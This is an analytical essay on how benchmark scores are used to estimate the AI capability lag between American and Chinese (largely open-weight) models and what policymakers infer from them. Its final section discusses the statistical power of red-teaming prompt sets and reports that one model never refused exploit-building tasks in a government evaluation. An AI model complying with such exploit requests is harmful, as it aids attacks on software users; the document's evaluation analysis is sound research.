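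Release dates can also make the lag jump overnight. On 19 April, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.1 at 149.94, less than a tenth of a point below GPT-5, so the lag was 8.4 months. The next day, Kimi K2.6 was released with a score 1.7 points higher, which cut the lag to 5.0 months. The lag then grew by a day every day until another model arrived. An average over many dates is much steadier than the lag on launch day, when most headlines appear.

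A lag estimated from one small benchmark is far less certain than one estimated from the index. If the frontier advances 14 index points a year, a month of progress raises the score of a model near 50% by about 2.3 percentage points on a benchmark with a gentle curve like WeirdML's, and by about 6 on one with a steep curve like ARC-AGI's. A standard error of 7.8 percentage points on 41 problems therefore equals about 1.3 to 3.4 months of progress, and a 95% interval would extend at least two and a half months each way. This conversion does not work near saturation, where a month of progress barely changes the score.

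Claims that a country has caught up sometimes rest on little evidence. The forum post *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models* infers a gap of under two months from an Artificial Analysis index on which Kimi K2.6 scored 54 and Opus 4.6, released in February, scored 53. On the ECI, Opus 4.6 leads Kimi K2.6 by 3.7 points. A reply to the post raises a separate objection, that Anthropic already had its stronger Mythos model internally in February.

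### The main estimates

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. The leading American models are closed and available only through their developers' services. Estimates of the US–China gap and the open–closed gap therefore compare mostly the same models.

| Estimate | Tests | Lag | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | ECI | 7 months on average | Ranged from 4 to 14 months over the period |
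| Epoch AI, open models, January to May 2026 | ECI | 4 months, or 6 by scores alone | Gap of 8 points, 90% interval 7 to 11 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 9 benchmarks | About 8 months | Scores ±28 points at 95% |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 9 benchmarks | About 6 months overall, 4 in cybersecurity | 95% bands around trend lines |
| UK AI Security Institute, open models, July 2026 | 70 narrow cybersecurity tests | 4 to 7 months | The range covers two models |

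When Epoch AI compares the United States and China, it treats scores within one index point as equal, which shortens the lag by a little under a month if scores rise smoothly. The longest gap was 14 months, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 until a Chinese model passed it in May 2024. When the data ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, then eight months old.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the closed one is not significantly better. Under a stricter rule, which requires the open model to score higher, the lag is six months. The two-month difference corresponds to about 2.3 index points, the margin in the Kimi K2.6 example.

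This rule repeats the mistake of treating a statistically insignificant gap as a tie. If the index were twice as noisy, the same models would appear to lag by only about two months, and if it had no noise, by six. The four-month figure is best read as the shortest lag consistent with the data, and six months as the better single estimate. Edwards and Emberson add that the true gap may be larger because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and companies don't always release their best closed models.

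### Two months or eight

The US government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, at the level of GPT-5. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro on par with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI used item response theory, with the simplifying assumption that every question separates strong and weak models equally well. It gave DeepSeek V4 a score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260, each with a 95% margin of error of 28 points. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 would solve 93% of tasks that DeepSeek V4 has a 50% chance of solving. American developers took about eight and a half months to make a gain of that size, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At that pace, sampling error in the gap is less than a month either way, so it can't explain the difference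 between two months and eight.

The choice of tests can.

| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (30 mathematics problems) | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (55 mathematics problems) | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (58 mathematics problems) | 94% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (489 tasks) | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (285 security challenges) | 46% | 32% |
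| PortBench (private software tasks) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 63% | 46% |

On the first six benchmarks, the two models score within about five points of each other, and DeepSeek V4 leads on four. On the last three, it trails by 14 to 17 points. Two of those three use questions that are not public, so the gap may be because DeepSeek's model is better tuned to public tests. A simpler possible explanation is that several of the public tests are nearly saturated, so any two strong models would score about the same on them.

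CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it didn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to publish. CAISI's set still reflects a judgment about what matters, since it gives equal weight to five subjects, including cybersecurity. CAISI also has an interest in the outcome, as it describes itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". A test set fixed in advance by a neutral body would be more convincing to both sides.

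In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the newest open model was similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and in cybersecurity to Opus 4.6, which was a little over four months older. The small mathematics tests would again have led to a different conclusion. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME against 97.1% for Opus 4.8, and 97.8% on SMT against 95.0% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. On PortBench, however, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. The mathematics scores also depended on a special prompt from the developer. Without it they were 5% to 10% lower, a larger difference than the gap between any two of these models on those tests.

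CAISI's standard errors for the smallest tests are probably too small to support claims about performance on new problems. The scores and errors for OTIS-AIME are consistent with running 30 problems seven times and treating the 210 results as independent, and GPT-5.5's perfect score has a standard error of 0.0. ExploitBench asks models to exploit 41 vulnerabilities in a web browser's software and grades each on 16 achievements. Its standard errors of about one point are consistent with three runs in which every achievement was counted separately. If the 41 vulnerabilities are the independent units, the true errors could be several times larger. However, GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 36 points on ExploitBench, which is more than four standard errors even if σ_D is 0.5.

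The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar estimate, 4 to 7 months, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 465*. AISI found GLM-5.2 closest to Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. Its estimate for most of 2025 was 6 to 10 months, which suggests that the gap has narrowed, at least on short cybersecurity tasks. Clark adds that the gap is slightly larger on longer tasks.

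### Gaps in percentages

Other widely quoted figures are percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index found the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. A month and a half later, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the lag at up to nine months.

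A 3% gap and a nine-month lag may both be correct, because a percentage gap does not correspond to a fixed number of months. The percentage also shrinks on any test that is close to saturation. For ratings like Arena's, it depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. If the leader is rated 1,500, a gap of 2.7% is about 40 points, which means people prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would cut the percentage to 1.6%, even though the votes would be the same.

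### Did Kimi K3 catch up?

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) and passed Opus 4.8 in Arena's broader text ranking. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, whose report was titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". The article also says that Kimi K3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Artificial Analysis' ranking.

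The Chamber's headline put the gap at a couple of weeks, which is what the most generous counting rule produces. Under that rule, a model released in mid-July that was better than everything before Fable 5 was about two to six weeks behind, because Fable 5 came out in June. The calculation does not account for noise in the rankings or for how far ahead Fable 5 was.

The ECI gives a longer lag. Kimi K3 scores 157.4 in the list of open-weight models in Kapulkin and Kershaw's appendix, a level that GPT-5.4 Pro passed four and a half months earlier, in early March. An allowance of one point either way for error or revisions to the index puts the lag at about three to five months. The newsletter Interconnects reached the same range, down from the six to nine months people had been debating. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, points out that the model's preliminary score was exactly on the existing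 trend for Chinese models. In that case, the launch of Kimi K3 was no evidence that China had sped up.

The answer was much clearer in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 "significantly below" the newest frontier models. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed* gives its score on the 41 ExploitBench tasks as 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of exploit, while leading American models did so on 20 tasks. If a single model had all 20 successes, the p-value would be about two in a million. When the gap is this wide, 41 tasks are enough to show that a model is still behind, though they are too few to show that one has caught up.

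Kimi K3 was therefore probably close to the frontier in building websites, some months behind overall, and further behind in hacking. A single statement that China had or hadn't caught up would be wrong about at least one of these.

### What policymakers infer from scores

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition, so estimates of the lag have an official role. When Kimi K3 appeared, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described American AI policy as at a crossroads.

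Export controls on advanced chips are the policy people most often connect with the lag, and Ahmed lists them among the pressures on Chinese developers. But the lag alone can't show whether the controls work. Supporters can cite a long lag as proof of success or a short one as a reason to tighten the controls, and opponents can cite a short lag as proof of failure. Testing the controls would require comparing the lag with the one China would have had without them, which no benchmark measures. Epoch's index can't provide a before-and-after comparison either, because its data start in January 2023 and the United States first restricted these chips in October 2022.

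According to a Chinese account, Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), the report *Red Lines* from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, puts China 3 to 12 months behind. It finds leading Chinese models 5 to 10 points below GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on tests such as SWE-Bench Pro, but considers them good enough to support intelligence analysis and operational planning. Being good enough means exceeding some useful level, so that claim would hold even if the gap were twice as wide. However, it needs evidence that coding scores predict performance in intelligence work.

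The same report recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of each major release. CAISI took a week for DeepSeek V4 and about three weeks for GLM-5.2. A three-day limit would favour short automatic tests with few runs, which can find large gaps and obvious weaknesses but can't show that two models are equal. An assessment on that schedule would be more useful if it included a range for the lag and a date for fuller results.

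### The House report on Chinese open-weight models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. The report's main examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The report recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

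Little of the argument depends on scores. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the models' spread to "cost, customization, and near-frontier performance", and finds that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance buyers want. The first claim is safe because every estimate in the table above is compatible with "near-frontier", and a company adopting a model needs it to be good enough, not level with the best. Scores from the first half of 2026 give the second claim some support. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model, had an index score of 140.8, almost 11 points below Kimi K2.6.

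A third finding is that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. Benchmarks can neither confirm nor refute this, because models developed in different ways can get identical scores.

The case for restrictions rests mainly on security and dependence. The chairs compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later took years and billions of dollars. In an April letter, the House Homeland Security Committee quoted Airbnb's chief executive as preferring Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap", and warned of censorship and threats to customers' data. These arguments would be nearly as strong if the lag were eight months instead of four. If anything, cheap models a little behind the frontier are the most likely to spread in the way the chairs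 fear.

Scores matter more for estimating what buyers would lose under a restriction. CAISI looked for an American model comparable to DeepSeek V4 in price and performance and found one, GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. CAISI calls the models' capability scores similar, at 800 for DeepSeek V4 and 749 for GPT-5.4 mini. If the errors are independent, the stated margins of 28 and 46 points mean the true gap could be anywhere from about zero to 105 points. At the top of that range, GPT-5.4 mini would be about two months behind DeepSeek V4, so a buyer who had to switch might lose some capability, though probably not much.

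Some companies choose open models mainly because they can modify them and run them on their own machines, which that comparison leaves out. In a letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairs themselves accept that Chinese models can offer competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization. Their proposed remedy includes building American open models. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that a bill with a similar aim advanced in September.

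The report also warns that Chinese models' behaviour "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is statistically correct, since a test of 2,100 prompts would miss a fault that occurs on one prompt in 10,000 about 80% of the time. But the same is true of every model, including American ones, and a clean result is not evidence of a hidden fault. Any reason for treating Chinese models differently must therefore rest on something other than the test result, such as Chinese law or who controls the developer.

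### Safety decisions

Developers and regulators also use small tests to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In red-teaming, testers try to make a model produce harmful output and usually report the share of prompts that succeed. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined eight widely used sets of such prompts.

Kaur asked whether each set was large enough to show that a new model is safer than an old one. If the old model gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and the new one to 0.5%, a comparison would detect the improvement between 14.9% and 59.3% of the time, depending on the set. Detecting it with 80% power takes about 3,679 prompts for each model, and the largest set has 2,100.

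The lowest figure in that range is for XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts measure unnecessary refusals, and the highest is for SafetyBench, a multiple-choice quiz. Neither test is designed to elicit harm. The best-known sets of harmful requests, AdvBench (520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), have 22.6% and 18.7% power. Kaur acknowledges that the harm rates are also assumptions, and halving a rate of 8% would be much easier to detect.

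Kaur's calculation assumes the two models are given different prompts. Giving both the same prompts would reduce the number needed, as it does in capability tests. In the best case, where the new model fails only on prompts that the old one also failed, about 1,350 prompts would be enough, which is still more than twice the size of AdvBench.

Showing that one model's harm rate is below some limit is easier. A model with a true rate of 1% would have a less than 5% chance of giving no harmful answers to 299 prompts, so a clean result on that many prompts is good evidence that the rate is below 1%. Seven of the eight sets are large enough for this. A clean result on AdvBench's 520 prompts puts the rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence.

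| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 |

A developer could therefore have good evidence that a new model fails on fewer than one prompt in 170, but almost no evidence that it is safer than the previous model. A rule that allows release only if the harm rate is below 1% needs a few hundred test prompts, while a rule that requires the model to be at least as safe as the last one needs thousands. Failing to find a difference between the two models doesn't satisfy the second rule. Kaur calculates that even a clean result on 100,000 prompts would be too weak to certify safety for harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, and argues that developers should then find other kinds of evidence instead of building larger tests.

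These figures assume independent prompts, but prompt sets often contain many variations on a few templates. If AdvBench's prompts came in groups of ten with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would be equivalent to about 274 independent ones, just short of the 299. Kaur also compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found little resemblance. A bound on the harm rate applies to prompts like those in the test, and attackers may use different ones.

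A single safeguard failure can be more informative about what a model is able to do than a perfect record of refusals. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building working exploits, and the model never refused. This puts its refusal rate on such tasks below 26% with 95% confidence, which is enough to conclude that the safeguards don't reliably block this kind of work. By contrast, a model that refused all 30 prompts in CAISI's set of openly malicious cyber requests could still comply with up to 9.5% of similar requests, at the same confidence level.
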